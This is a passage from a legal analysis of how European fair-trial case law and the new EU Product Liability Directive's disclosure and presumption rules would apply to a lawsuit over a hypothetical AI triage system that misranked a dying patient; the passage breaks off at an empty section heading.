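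Austrian law had left Bönisch with counter-samples from the same pieces of meat. A university institute tested them and found only 0.75 and 0.12 parts per billion, but the court heard the institute's director as an ordinary witness. He could not enter the courtroom until he was called, had to answer questions from the court's expert as well as the judge, and afterwards had to sit in the public gallery. The court's expert stayed throughout and also questioned the accused. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach of equality of arms. It relied on the general right to a fair hearing in Article 6(1) because the clause on questioning witnesses, read literally, does not mention experts. That made it easier for the Court to use the same reasoning in later civil cases.

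The counter-samples are a useful model for AI disputes. If the authorities had kept all the meat, the defence would have had no test results to set against the official ones. For an AI system, the equivalent is a preserved copy of the version involved in the incident. In *Bönisch*, the food institute's director dismissed the lower results as the product of an imprecise technique. Such disputes are less likely if the experts agree on a technique before the tests.

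In *Sara Lind Eggertsdóttir v. Iceland* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights applied these ideas to a dispute over hospital care. The applicant, born at Iceland's national hospital in 1998, had severe brain damage. Her parents blamed a catheter that staff had left bent in an artery for about 32 hours, while the state blamed a lack of oxygen before the birth. A district court made up of a professional judge, a paediatrician and an obstetrician awarded her compensation. The Supreme Court then put 19 questions to the State Medico-Legal Board, a public body that advises courts on medicine. The Board found no mistake in the position of the catheter, and the Supreme Court overturned the award.

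Four of the Board's nine members worked at the hospital, and three of them formed the panel that prepared its opinion. None of the four had treated the child or worked in the departments concerned. The European Court of Human Rights still unanimously found a violation and awarded 75,000 euros in damages. The doctors had to judge their colleagues' performance in a case about their own employer's liability, and their superior, the hospital's chief medical executive, had already endorsed criticism of the district court's judgment. The Supreme Court had given the Board's opinion significant weight. The Council of Europe's *Iceland*, a page on judgments the country has implemented, credits the case with improving how Icelandic courts handle medical disputes.

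Two Slovenian cases with opposite outcomes come close to showing when a court may rely on one party's own experts. In both, a disabled person sued the state pensions institute over a benefit, and the domestic courts relied on the institute's medical commissions and refused to appoint an independent expert. In *Korošec v. Slovenia* (2015), the applicant had a progressive muscle disease and needed help around the clock. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation after considering the commissions' task, their position within the institute and the weight that the judges gave their opinions. The institute's board appointed the commissions' members, their findings on Korošec's health were decisive, and he could not challenge those findings without an independent expert.

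In *Devinar v. Slovenia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by six votes to one against Verena Devinar, a former cleaner with wrist and arm problems. The majority held that she had disputed the commissions' findings without saying what was wrong with them, and had submitted nothing, such as a note from her general practitioner, to support her request for an independent expert. One judge in the majority, Vincent De Gaetano, feared that a ruling in her favour would create an automatic right to additional experts whatever the state of the evidence. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, dissenting, pointed out that the majority distinguished the case from *Korošec* on the basis of a general practitioner's opinion that the reasoning in *Korošec* had not mentioned. He thought Devinar needed an independent expert precisely because she lacked the medical knowledge to find the errors herself.

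Pinto de Albuquerque seems right about *Korošec*, but later cases followed the majority. In *Hamzagić v. Croatia* (2021), a disability pension case, the European Court of Human Rights again found no violation, although the national courts had relied on the authority's in-house experts. So working for the opponent does not in itself disqualify an expert. The claimant needs either an objective reason to doubt the expert's neutrality or some evidence that the findings are wrong. If the claimant has either, and the judges still let the expert's opinion decide the case and refuse to obtain another, there is probably a violation.

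A trial may be unfair even with a neutral expert if a party cannot take part. In the European Court of Human Rights case *Letinčić v. Croatia* (2016), a war veteran had killed his wife, her parents and then himself in 1993. His son applied for a benefit on the ground that the war had caused the mental illness behind the suicide. A psychiatric centre reported that there was no such link, and the authorities rejected the application without first sending the son the report. He called it illogical, since his father had been healthy before the war, and asked for another expert, but the courts refused. The Court found a violation. It later explained in *Devinar* that the son had been unable to participate effectively in the proceedings, a complaint that the applicant in that case never made. Lemmens (2016), in *Letinčić v. Croatia, Concurring Opinion of Judge Lemmens*, agreed with the result but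 thought the majority had set the requirements too high for the kind of court involved.

*Letinčić* also cited *Mantovanelli* for the statement that parties "must in all instances" be able to attend a court expert's interviews or see the documents used, although *Mantovanelli* had said that no such general principle exists. This looks like a drafting slip. The civil guide of the European Court of Human Rights contains both versions, but it cites *Test-Achats v. Belgium* (2022) for the *Mantovanelli* version. A claimant's lawyer can quote *Letinčić*, but the developer's lawyer will probably reply with *Test-Achats*.

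### Who could examine an AI system neutrally

Many of the people who understand large AI models best work for the companies that build them. Others used to work for them and may still own shares, and academics may depend on them for grants or computing power. No judgment discussed here concerns an AI expert, so the standard for such experts' independence has to come from cases about doctors and food inspectors.

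Iceland's government argued that, in a country of some 300,000 people, it was impossible to find suitable specialists with no ties to the national hospital. AI developers could easily make a similar argument. The European Court of Human Rights said it would not vary its standards for practical reasons. That remark was about courts, and experts do not have to be as independent as judges, but the finding against Iceland shows that a shortage of experts did not excuse the Board's composition. The girl's lawyer suggested asking Icelandic doctors working abroad, and a court with an AI case can likewise look for experts outside its own country.

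The court can also look for experts outside the AI industry. Finding out whether the triage model underrates chest pain requires writing realistic cases, running them and counting the errors. An emergency physician and a statistician could design most of that test, and a software engineer could operate the system. The court would need specialists in the inner workings of large models only if it wanted to know why the errors occurred.

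The developer's own engineers should not be the court's experts on whether their employer released a defective model. Like the Icelandic doctors, they would have to judge their colleagues. They could still testify as witnesses or explain how such systems work in general, as long as the court did not treat the explanation as a neutral opinion on liability.

University researchers are a harder case. In *Test-Achats*, according to the civil guide of the European Court of Human Rights, the national court's expert chaired a university institute that had formed a partnership with one of the parties. The European Court found a breach of equality of arms, although the other party had been able to criticise the report before the judges. The report had been decisive, and the national court had refused to exclude it. A professor whose laboratory has a research agreement with the triage developer would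 therefore be a risky choice. One who once accepted a small grant from a different AI company is probably acceptable. A competitor's engineer has no reason to protect the developer but may have a reason to harm it, and would learn its secrets during the examination.

Official registers of court experts would be of limited help. Custers counts 22 EU countries with such registers. The French register lists about 10,000 people, and France's association of registered experts has had a computing branch since 1992. But registration mainly checks competence. It does not show whether an expert has ties to a particular developer, so the court should ask about employment, shares and funding before the appointment. The family must also raise any objection in time. In *Tabak v. Croatia* (2022), the expert's position in the defendant company raised an apparent problem of neutrality, but the claimant,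 who had a lawyer, never raised it in the national courts, and the complaint failed.

### Taking part in tests on a model

In *Mantovanelli*, taking part would have meant attending five interviews and seeing the documents in time to comment. With an AI model, the choice of tests matters at least as much. An expert who enters textbook descriptions of heart attacks may find that the triage system performs very well, but the nurse may have typed something shorter and vaguer, with a misspelling. The family's lawyer would want the expert to use the exact words from the log and then vary them, for example by changing the patient's age or sex or adding a detail the nurse left out.

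The parties should agree on the test inputs, and on what counts as an error, before anyone sees a result. Otherwise each side can call unfavourable results unrepresentative. Many models also give different outputs for the same input, so the expert would have to run each case repeatedly and record every output. If the system ranked the dead man's symptoms as low urgency in three runs out of a hundred, both parties would have that figure, though they would still dispute what it meant.

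If the family attend the runs, they can check whether the expert used the same instructions and safety filters as the hospital had, and whether the version number matched the one in the log. Where secrecy is a real concern, a technical adviser could attend for them under a duty of confidentiality. The family need such an adviser in any case, because a right to comment on a draft report is of little use to people who cannot follow it. Legal aid that covers a lawyer but no technical help would leave much of the problem unsolved.

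Questioning the engineers is the closest parallel to *Mantovanelli*. The five people Guilmet interviewed worked for the hospital, just as the engineers who could explain why the developer replaced the old version work for the developer. If the court's expert interviews them in private and relies on what they said, a claimant could cite the judgment almost word for word. The family's lawyer might ask whether anyone had reported problems with chest pain, a question that an expert interested mainly in software might not think to ask.

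Article 6 does not guarantee every part of this. In *Cangı and Others v. Türkiye* (2023), national courts refused to put the applicants' questions to the experts. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this refusal because the courts' own questions had covered the central issue. It still found a violation, because the applicants had not been able to see the materials on which the main experts based their conclusions. A judge could therefore probably reject some of the family's test inputs if the remaining ones addressed the ranking of chest pain. Withholding the inputs and outputs behind the expert's conclusions would be much harder to defend.

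To get an independent expert, the family must make a stronger case than Devinar did. It should be enough for a cardiologist to say that any competent nurse or doctor would have treated the recorded symptoms as urgent, since that is a specific reason to think the ranking was wrong. The court should not expect the family to identify the technical fault, because the developer keeps the model closed and no outside engineer can examine it the way a general practitioner can examine a patient's arm.

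### The risk that the expert repeats the developer's account

A court's expert has to learn about the system from somebody, and the people who know it best work for the developer being sued. Critics of the shared examination fear that the expert will repeat the developer's explanation in neutral language, and that a judge may trust that explanation more than if it had come directly from the developer.

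Courts have accepted such explanations uncritically. Custers describes a lawsuit in which drivers wanted to know how Uber processed their personal data. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted the company's statement that a system called Driver's Profiles contained no profiles of drivers, and asked no further questions. An appeal court overturned most of that ruling in 2023. It held that Uber had to justify its refusals in more detail because Uber held most of the information needed to decide the case. An expert can make the same mistake as the first court, particularly one who never sees the raw data, as in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya*.

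Supporters can reply that these examples show what happens without participation. An expert who runs agreed inputs through the right version of the system gets results that don't depend on anyone's explanation. An engineer who claims that the system handles chest pain well has to do so in front of the family's adviser, who can ask for the figures. The judge must also evaluate the expert's findings because, as Custers warns, experts would be deciding the cases if courts always followed them blindly.

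A shared examination works well when the dispute is about how the model behaves, but less well when it is about what the developer knew. Running the model will not reveal an internal email about chest pain, and nobody outside the company may know to ask for it. An expert who works on the developer's own servers also has to trust that the model there is the one from the night of the death, unless somebody outside the company kept a copy or can verify it. A shared examination can mean that the developer doesn't have to give its model to the family, but the expert still needs real access, including to the records.

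The case law does not settle how to get that access from an unwilling company. In *Mantovanelli*, *Eggertsdóttir*, *Korošec*, *Letinčić* and *Devinar*, the opponent was a public body, and none of the judgments depended on a refusal to give the expert material. A private developer might refuse to cooperate, or might have deleted the old version months before the family sued. Even a neutral expert working with both parties present would then have no model to test.

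## The view that a shifted burden of proof can replace access

A judge has to rule even when an expert has no model to test. Claimants normally have to prove their case, so if nobody can find out why the triage system ranked the man as low urgency, his family lose. Supporters of a shifted burden of proof accept that a model may stay closed, but they want the developer to lose if the reason remains unknown.

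Courts have two main tools for this. An adverse inference is a court's conclusion that evidence a party withheld or destroyed would have hurt that party's case. For example, a judge might infer that a missing test report showed the triage system performing poorly on chest pain, but the judge is usually free not to. A rebuttable presumption is a fact the court treats as proved unless the other party disproves it. Legislators decide in advance when it applies, and when it does, the judge must treat the triage system as defective until the developer shows otherwise.

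Part of the case for shifting the burden of proof is that it changes the developer's incentives. A developer can test its own system more cheaply than anyone else can, and if it would lose by staying silent, it has a reason to produce the internal report that the family would never have known to request. The family might also win without paying anyone to interpret the weights.

### *Baljak*: a family who could not prove who fired

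*Case of Baljak and Others v. Croatia* (European Court of Human Rights, 2021) gives the approach some support under Article 6. In August 1995, during an offensive to retake territory from Serbian forces, Croatian soldiers captured a man identified as S.B. They held him in a basement with about twenty other people and led him and several other men away the next day. Two women who had been in the basement heard gunshots outside. His body, which had a gunshot wound to the head, was found in 2002 in a grave with those of the other men.

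His relatives sued the Croatian state in 2005. The Croatian courts dismissed the claim because no witness had seen him die, and enemy forces might have killed him. They also relied on a statute that presumed harm caused by Croatian forces in a combat area to be war damage unless the claimant proved otherwise. The state did not pay for war damage. The trial court ordered each relative to pay the state about 2,330 euros in costs.

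The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach of Article 6(1). It usually accepts national courts' assessment of evidence unless their findings are arbitrary or manifestly unreasonable, and it held that the Croatian courts' findings were. In earlier cases about the right to life, it had put the burden of explanation on the authorities when the facts of a detainee's death lay wholly or largely within their exclusive knowledge. The Croatian courts had imposed "an unattainable standard of proof" by expecting the relatives to prove who killed S.B. The Court had reasoned the same way earlier that year in *Trivkanović v. Croatia (no. 2)*, a case about a mother whose sons had died after their detention (Strasbourg Observers, 2021).

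The triage family could use *Baljak* against a judge who refused them access to the model and then dismissed their claim because they had not identified the fault in it. Only the developer knows most of what happened inside the system, much as only the soldiers in *Baljak* knew what happened outside the basement. A court that requires proof only the defendant could supply is arguably asking for the impossible.

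The comparison has limits. The Croatian state had detained S.B. and had a duty to investigate his death, whereas a software company does not detain patients. Croatia's own Supreme Court had shifted the burden to the state in similar cases. The European Court of Human Rights also called the standard of proof particularly unacceptable because of the seriousness of the acts. *Baljak* is good authority against impossible demands for proof, but it does not establish that Article 6 requires a presumption against a private developer. Claimants in the EU have to look to legislation for such a presumption.

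### Which products the new directive covers, and where

The legislation is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, which replaces a directive from 1985. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by its defective product, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. "Product" now expressly includes software. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), an article on the German version, explains that the rules also cover AI systems and cloud services. The rules exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

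A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including whether the product continues to learn after its release. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This rule applies to the triage case, since hospitals use such systems to stop people from dying in waiting rooms. But a product is not defective merely because a better version came later, so the fact that the developer replaced the old model does not prove the family's case.

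The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. It doesn't help a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejected, or someone whose reputation a chatbot damaged.

Another gap is that product liability may not cover information. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product because it printed a harmful health tip. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin who advised the German parliament on its bill, argued in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the same exclusion would apply if a chatbot gave someone grossly wrong medical advice. The triage developer might therefore describe its ranking as mere information. The family could answer that sorting patients is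 the system's function, and that a hospital acts on the ranking much as a driver relies on a warning light. The family's reading seems better, but the courts have yet to decide how to distinguish software from information.

The directive's start date may exclude more people than any of these definitions. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, which left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones until a correction in May 2026.) If the hospital's system was already on the market, the 1985 directive still applies, and it has no equivalent of the new disclosure rules or presumptions. A later update might bring an older system under the new rules if it counted as a substantial modification. Many of the AI incidents that reach court over the next few years will probably involve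 older systems.

Each member state must also pass its own law by 9 December 2026. Hungary did so in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 states by the law firm Reed Smith. In August, the survey found draft laws in twelve countries, including Germany, and no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a German parliamentary vote for 8 October, and Nicolas reports that parliament passed the law, which applies from 9 December. In Austria, the government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

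If Spain missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a Spanish family could not rely on the directive itself against the developer, because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. The family could ask the court to interpret existing Spanish law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of that law allows, and they might have a claim against the state for the delay.

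### Disclosure under Article 9

The directive provides for disclosure as well as presumptions. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Plausibility is a lower standard than proof, and the triage family could probably meet it with the medical file and the same cardiologist's opinion that would support a request for an independent expert.

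The article does not list types of evidence. Test results, logs and change records all fit its wording, but query access is more doubtful, because running new inputs creates evidence that did not exist. The court can also order the developer to present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. A family who received ten million lines of logs would need that help. Reed Smith notes that this may mean compiling or classifying material rather than handing over the files as they are.

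Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, weighing the interests of both parties and of outsiders. A request for the chest-pain test results of the version that ranked the man should pass. A request for all the training data probably would not, especially if it contained other patients' records. Trade secrets are among the interests the judge must weigh, but the directive does not make them an automatic ground for refusal. It requires states to let judges protect a secret during and after the case, and EU courts have their own case law on how to do so.

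The defendant can also ask for disclosure, but it must show that it needs the evidence to counter the claim. For instance, the developer might request the man's earlier medical records to argue that his heart was too badly damaged for prompt treatment to have saved him.

Article 9 applies only once the family have sued, and it reaches only evidence the defendant has. Wagner sees little practical need for disclosure before a lawsuit. In his view, a company that knows it will have to open its files in court has a reason to show them earlier if they would deter the claimant from bringing a hopeless case. That makes sense when the records support the company, but a company whose records would help the family has no such reason, and the directive doesn't oblige it to keep the old model while they find a lawyer. Wagner also points out that the claimant cannot use the article to get evidence from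 regulators, even though manufacturers have to report safety problems to them.

The family may also be unable to get the hospital's part of the logs. The hospital did not make the system, so the family would normally sue it for negligence, and Article 9 does not cover that claim.

### The presumptions in Article 10

Article 10 begins with the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then relaxes that rule through presumptions that apply in five situations. The defendant may rebut each of them, but the directive does not set how strong the rebuttal must be, which leaves the standard largely to national law.

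| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | How the triage developer might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The defect | Show by other evidence that this version handled chest pain safely |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The defect | Show that the breach had no effect on how the system ranked patients |
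| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The defect | Show that the ranking was reasonable given what the nurse typed |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect | The causal link | Show that the man would have died even with immediate treatment |
| Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Show that proof is not excessively difficult, or that something else explains the death |

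The presumption for failing to disclose comes closest to replacing access. It works like a compulsory adverse inference, but it is more generous to the claimant than the usual kind because the judge does not have to guess what the missing file contained. Its main weakness is that a developer that deleted the old model before anyone sued could say that the model was no longer at its disposal, so it had not failed to disclose anything.

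The family would then have to rely on national law about destroyed evidence. German courts, for example, can accept a party's account of a document if the opponent destroyed it to prevent its use. A developer that deletes every old version after ninety days can say it had no such purpose. If national law does not hold routine deletion against the developer, a retention schedule may protect it better than a trade secret claim would.

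The presumption for breaches of safety rules could be valuable because the EU's AI Act imposes duties for high-risk systems, including a duty to enable logging. The family would still have to show that the rule the developer broke was meant to protect patients against this risk. Wagner also found a contradiction in the directive. Under Article 7, a product that lacks the safety the law requires is defective, but under Article 10, a breach of safety rules only leads the court to presume a defect, which the defendant can disprove. He expects that the Court of Justice will have to resolve this.

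The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A wrong triage ranking is rarely that clear. Good systems misjudge some patients, as good doctors do, so a single mistake does not show a malfunction. It could show one if the log recorded textbook heart attack symptoms next to the lowest possible ranking.

The remaining presumption, which covers excessive difficulty, is the one most clearly suited to AI. The directive's preamble lists machine learning among the technologies that may make proof too hard. Under the preamble, claimants need not explain how an AI system works, or why its workings make the causal link harder to establish. But they must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the directive does not define "likely".

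Suppose the developer discloses its tests, and they show that the old version missed 9 per cent of heart attacks while experienced triage nurses miss 3 per cent. The family cannot say which part of the model was responsible, and perhaps the developer cannot either, but under Article 10 the family should not have to. The figures, together with the cardiologist's opinion, make a defect likely. The developer might rebut the presumption by showing that the test cases were unusually hard, or that the old version did well on symptoms like the dead man's.

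The family must also show that the defect caused the death. If the court finds the system defective, it would also presume the causal link, because death from an untreated heart attack is the kind of harm one would expect from a system that underrates chest pain. The dispute would then be mostly about medicine, for instance whether treatment within the first hour would have saved him, and both sides can find doctors to testify about that.

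Even without rebutting the presumptions, a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Wagner knows of no manufacturer that has succeeded with this defence in forty years of German practice. Some states do not allow it, and Reed Smith expects Finland to continue excluding it. A developer cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software or an update under the developer's control.

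### Claims based on fault

None of this covers the family's negligence claim against the hospital, or most claims over discrimination, reputation or purely financial loss. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such cases in September 2022, alongside the new product rules. According to a text circulated by the Council of the EU, victims of AI might face very high up-front costs and longer proceedings, and some would not sue at all. A passage on EU Monitor shows that the Commission also feared that, without a directive, member states would adapt their own rules in different ways.

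Liability under the proposal would have required fault. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose relevant evidence about a system suspected of causing harm. Emergency triage systems are on the AI Act's high-risk list, so a court could have ordered the hospital as well as the developer to disclose evidence. People could have applied for an order before suing if they had asked for the evidence and been refused, and courts could also have ordered companies to preserve it. If a defendant disobeyed either order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, the court would also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did.

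Critics objected that this disclosure rule covered compliance paperwork but not technical evidence. The Commission had justified the rule by pointing to the documents and logs that the AI Act requires companies to keep, which victims had no right to see. A file written to satisfy a regulator may record that the developer tested the system on patients with chest pain, but not include the results for each patient, let alone a way to run the model again. The critics misdescribed the rule's wording, since "relevant evidence" was broad enough to cover more than such files. But they fairly predicted how courts might have used it, because judges would have had to keep disclosure proportionate, and an existing file would have been the easiest thing to order.

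No court tested the prediction, because the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. That reply does not address the family's difficulty, because the AI Act regulates companies and does not set out how an injured person proves a claim for damages.

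For now, national law governs fault claims, including who has to prove what and which files the court can open. Wagner points out that German law gives special disclosure rights to owners of patents and trade marks, victims of cartels and some investors, but not to people injured in road accidents or by defective medicines. Claimants seem to lack such rights even when they sue a manufacturer under the general law of negligence instead of the product liability statute. He calls this absurd. He thinks the EU was right to abandon the AI Liability Directive, but he wants a general right to disclosure in all civil cases, which would help the family more than the proposal would have.

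### Winning without finding out why

A family can win under Article 10 without ever learning why the man died. Something similar happened in *Baljak*. The Court awarded the relatives 3,000 euros jointly, but nobody had investigated the killing and the judgment does not identify who fired. A developer with a damaging internal report might even choose to withhold it, accept the presumption and pay, while other hospitals went on using a similar model.

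Supporters of the presumptions can reply that a civil court's job is to decide claims, and a regulator's is to investigate dangerous products. This is convincing on Article 6, because a family who have won their case can hardly complain that it was unfair to them. It is less convincing for the next family harmed. The directive requires states to publish final appeal judgments in product liability cases, but a judgment that rests on a defendant's refusal to disclose evidence will contain little that another claimant could use.

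The presumptions also do not help claimants who lack the few facts needed to trigger them. The man in the triage case died three hours after a plainly surprising ranking. A different system might instead recommend slightly too much of a blood thinner for elderly patients. Each dose looks reasonable, some of these patients would have bled anyway, and the pattern is visible only in data from thousands of patients. A widow with only her spouse's medical file might not know that she has a claim, and if she sued, she would struggle to make it plausible.

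The usual answer is that plausibility is a low threshold and disclosure can supply the rest. For the widow, one published warning about the system might be enough to get the developer's data, and the data might then show that a defect was likely. But she would then be relying mainly on access to the evidence. The directive's presumption on excessive difficulty applies only where the claimant's problems remain "despite the disclosure of evidence". Shifting the burden mainly helps claimants who have received evidence they cannot interpret, and punishes defendants who refuse to provide any, so it cannot completely replace access.

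Business groups make the opposite complaint. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) argued in *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the rules on disclosure and presumptions contradict basic principles of German civil procedure. It feared that claimants would use lawsuits to search company files for a case, and asked for better protection of trade secrets. The European Justice Forum, another business organisation, wants the Commission to clarify when courts should apply the Article 10 presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. National versions already differ. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or more lenient national rules.

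Companies also have a right to a fair trial, as *Dombo* shows, and they could use *Baljak* to challenge a presumption against them. The Croatian statute in that case contained a presumption in favour of the state, which helped to defeat a family who had no realistic means of rebutting it. A developer could make the same complaint if it can disprove a presumption only by explaining why a neural network produced one particular ranking, since its own engineers may not know.

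In most cases a judge can avoid this problem by accepting evidence of how the system performs. The developer does not need to explain the ranking if it can show, with tests the family's expert can check, that the system was as safe as people were entitled to expect. The court can protect any secrets in those tests. A developer that deleted the model and the results will find rebuttal hard because of its own actions.

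Small companies have a better complaint. Suppose the triage developer built its product on a much larger company's general-purpose model and has never seen the model's weights or safety tests. As the manufacturer of the finished product, the developer is liable for a defective component it integrated, and the presumptions apply against it even though it knows little more than the family does. The directive also lets the family sue the component's maker, and a company that pays damages can usually seek a contribution from the others. A fair court would have to give the small developer time to get the larger company's evidence, or bring that company into the case, before counting the developer's failure to produce the evidence against it.

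A shifted burden does not help the nurse in her criminal trial. The prosecutor already has to prove her guilt, and in *Salabiaku v. France* (1988) the European Court of Human Rights allowed presumptions against an accused person only within reasonable limits that respect the rights of the defence. Even if a civil court had presumed the triage system defective, its judgment would not show that she typed the symptoms correctly, and she needs the log to show that.

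## The view that national evidence law may leave the model closed

A judge could refuse the triage family access to the model and decide their claim on the remaining evidence. Supporters of this approach say Article 6 of the Convention permits it, because the article guarantees a fair hearing but leaves each state to decide how its courts gather evidence. Some states have broad disclosure and others have very little, and the European Court of Human Rights has not imposed a single system. Legislators can create a right to examine models if people harmed by AI systems need one.

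Much of the language of the European Court of Human Rights supports this view. According to its civil guide, national courts decide whether proposed evidence is relevant and how much it proves, and the parties must submit enough evidence to support their case. The *Mantovanelli* dissenters showed similar restraint in expecting the parents to use their own expert to answer the court's.

Even on this view, a judge cannot ignore the family's request. According to the guide, courts need sufficient reasons for refusing to hear a witness and must reply specifically to any argument that could decide the case. A judge who wrote only that the model was confidential would probably not meet these requirements.

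### *Schenk*: a secret recording

The main authority for leaving evidence law to the states is *Schenk v Switzerland* (1988). During a bitter divorce, Pierre Schenk anonymously hired Richard Pauty. Pauty said the job was to kill Schenk's wife, while Schenk said it was to collect information about her. Pauty went to the police, then secretly taped a telephone call in which he pretended to have killed her and hidden the body. Schenk replied that it was odd there had been no news. A Swiss court convicted Schenk, partly because of the tape.

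Schenk argued that the recording was unlawful and that using it made his trial unfair. The European Court of Human Rights answered that Article 6 "does not lay down any rules on the admissibility of evidence as such". It asked only whether the trial as a whole was fair, and found that it was. The recording was not the only evidence against him. According to inimoigustegiid.ee's *Euroopa Inimõiguste Kohus*, an Estonian guide to human rights law, the Court also took into account that Schenk could dispute the recording's authenticity, oppose its use and present his own witnesses.

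Four judges disagreed. Pettiti, Spielmann and colleagues (1988), in *Case of Schenk v. Switzerland*, acknowledged that the majority had confined its ruling to the particular facts, but they still objected to its reasoning. (Pettiti was less demanding nine years later, when he sided with France in *Mantovanelli*.)

*Schenk* is weaker support for a closed model than its best-known sentence suggests. According to the text of the judgment on Legal Tools, a legal database, an expert examined the cassette, found four breaks in the recording and explained at the trial why he was almost sure that nobody had edited it. Schenk could hear the tape and question that opinion. He wanted the court to exclude evidence, and a rule about which evidence a court may admit does not settle whether the triage family may see evidence that the developer has kept to itself.

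### *Regner*: a report the applicant never read

*Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017) is closer, because there the authorities did withhold evidence. Regner was a senior official at the Ministry of Defence. The National Security Authority revoked his security clearance without telling him why, on the basis of an intelligence report that neither he nor his lawyer ever saw. He challenged the decision in the Czech courts and lost.

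The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation, by ten votes to seven. The Court allows restrictions on disclosure only if they leave the essence of a fair trial intact and safeguards make up for the difficulties the restrictions cause.

The Czech judges' powers led the Grand Chamber to find the proceedings fair. The judges had unlimited access to the classified documents behind the decision, and they could question the reasons for secrecy, order disclosure of anything that did not deserve it and overturn the decision. They could also look beyond Regner's arguments, which mattered because he did not know what he had to argue against. He addressed them in person and in writing, and they gave reasons for their rulings. The Grand Chamber still thought it would have been desirable to give him at least a summary of the accusations.

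Five of the dissenting judges considered that summary essential. Without it, they wrote, Regner had to conduct his defence "blind" and the judges had to act as his advocate. They also pointed out that the intelligence services chose what went into the file, so even a judge who read all of it saw only what one side supplied.

Later cases suggest that it matters how much the party learns and how heavily the court relies on the secret material. In *UAB Ambercore DC and UAB Arcus Novus v. Lithuania* (2023), two companies lost a public tender because of alleged links to Russia's security service. They could not read the classified reports, but the decisions described the reports' content fairly explicitly and also rested on plenty of unclassified evidence. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the restriction. In *Corneschi v. Romania* (2022), it found a violation after asking whether the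 restriction was necessary and whether the applicant's lawyer had been able to defend him effectively.

A developer can argue from *Regner* that if an official can lose his job over a report he has never read, a family can surely lose a lawsuit without seeing files that nobody has used against them.

But the Czech judges in *Regner* had read the report. A judge in the triage case could likewise read the developer's internal test results and decide whether the family should have them, but would need an expert to learn anything from the weights. *Regner* supports withholding evidence from a party, but it gives little support for keeping the model from the court as well, because none of the safeguards in that case would remain.

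The reason for secrecy was also stronger, because the Court gives states some latitude over national security that a company protecting its market position cannot claim. Even governments have to justify secrecy. In *Tinnelly and Sons Ltd and Others and McElduff and Others* (1998), which arose from discrimination claims in Northern Ireland, the Court held that the executive's mere assertion cannot displace a person's right to have a court decide a dispute. A developer's assertion that something is a trade secret should not carry more weight than a government's assertion.

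### *McGinley and Egan*: two men who did not ask

Supporters of the restrictive view can also point to claimants who lost because they had not used the procedure open to them. In *McGinley and Egan v United Kingdom* (1998), a European Court of Human Rights case, the applicants had been on or near Christmas Island in the Pacific during British nuclear tests in 1958. Both later claimed pensions for illnesses they blamed on radiation, but the Ministry of Defence said the tests had not exposed them to dangerous levels. To win before the Pensions Appeal Tribunal, they needed reliable evidence that cast reasonable doubt on the ministry's claim, and they accused the state of withholding their medical records and radiation measurements.

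The British government took the restrictive view that Article 6 contains no general right of access to information held by public authorities and requires only suitable procedures for deciding civil claims fairly. The tribunal had such a procedure, under which a claimant could ask its president, within six weeks of receiving the government's case, to order a department to disclose documents. Neither man had done so. The Court found by six votes to three that there had been no violation.

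The European Commission of Human Rights had unanimously reached the opposite conclusion. It thought the men would have struggled to trace the documents and a minister could have withheld them on security grounds, so the men's access to the tribunal was "more theoretical than real". The three dissenting judges went further, saying the men had a right to be told what might happen to them without having to ask.

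Like *Sigurður Einarsson*, the majority's ruling gives the triage family a reason to request the evidence formally, and it also helps a family who cannot name the files they need. The government told the Court that the men could have asked in general terms for evidence behind the claim that they had received no radiation, and the Court saw no reason to doubt this. The triage family would similarly ask for the evidence behind the developer's claim that its system handles chest pain safely. A country that relies on *McGinley and Egan* therefore needs a procedure that accepts such requests.

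### What the developer stands to lose

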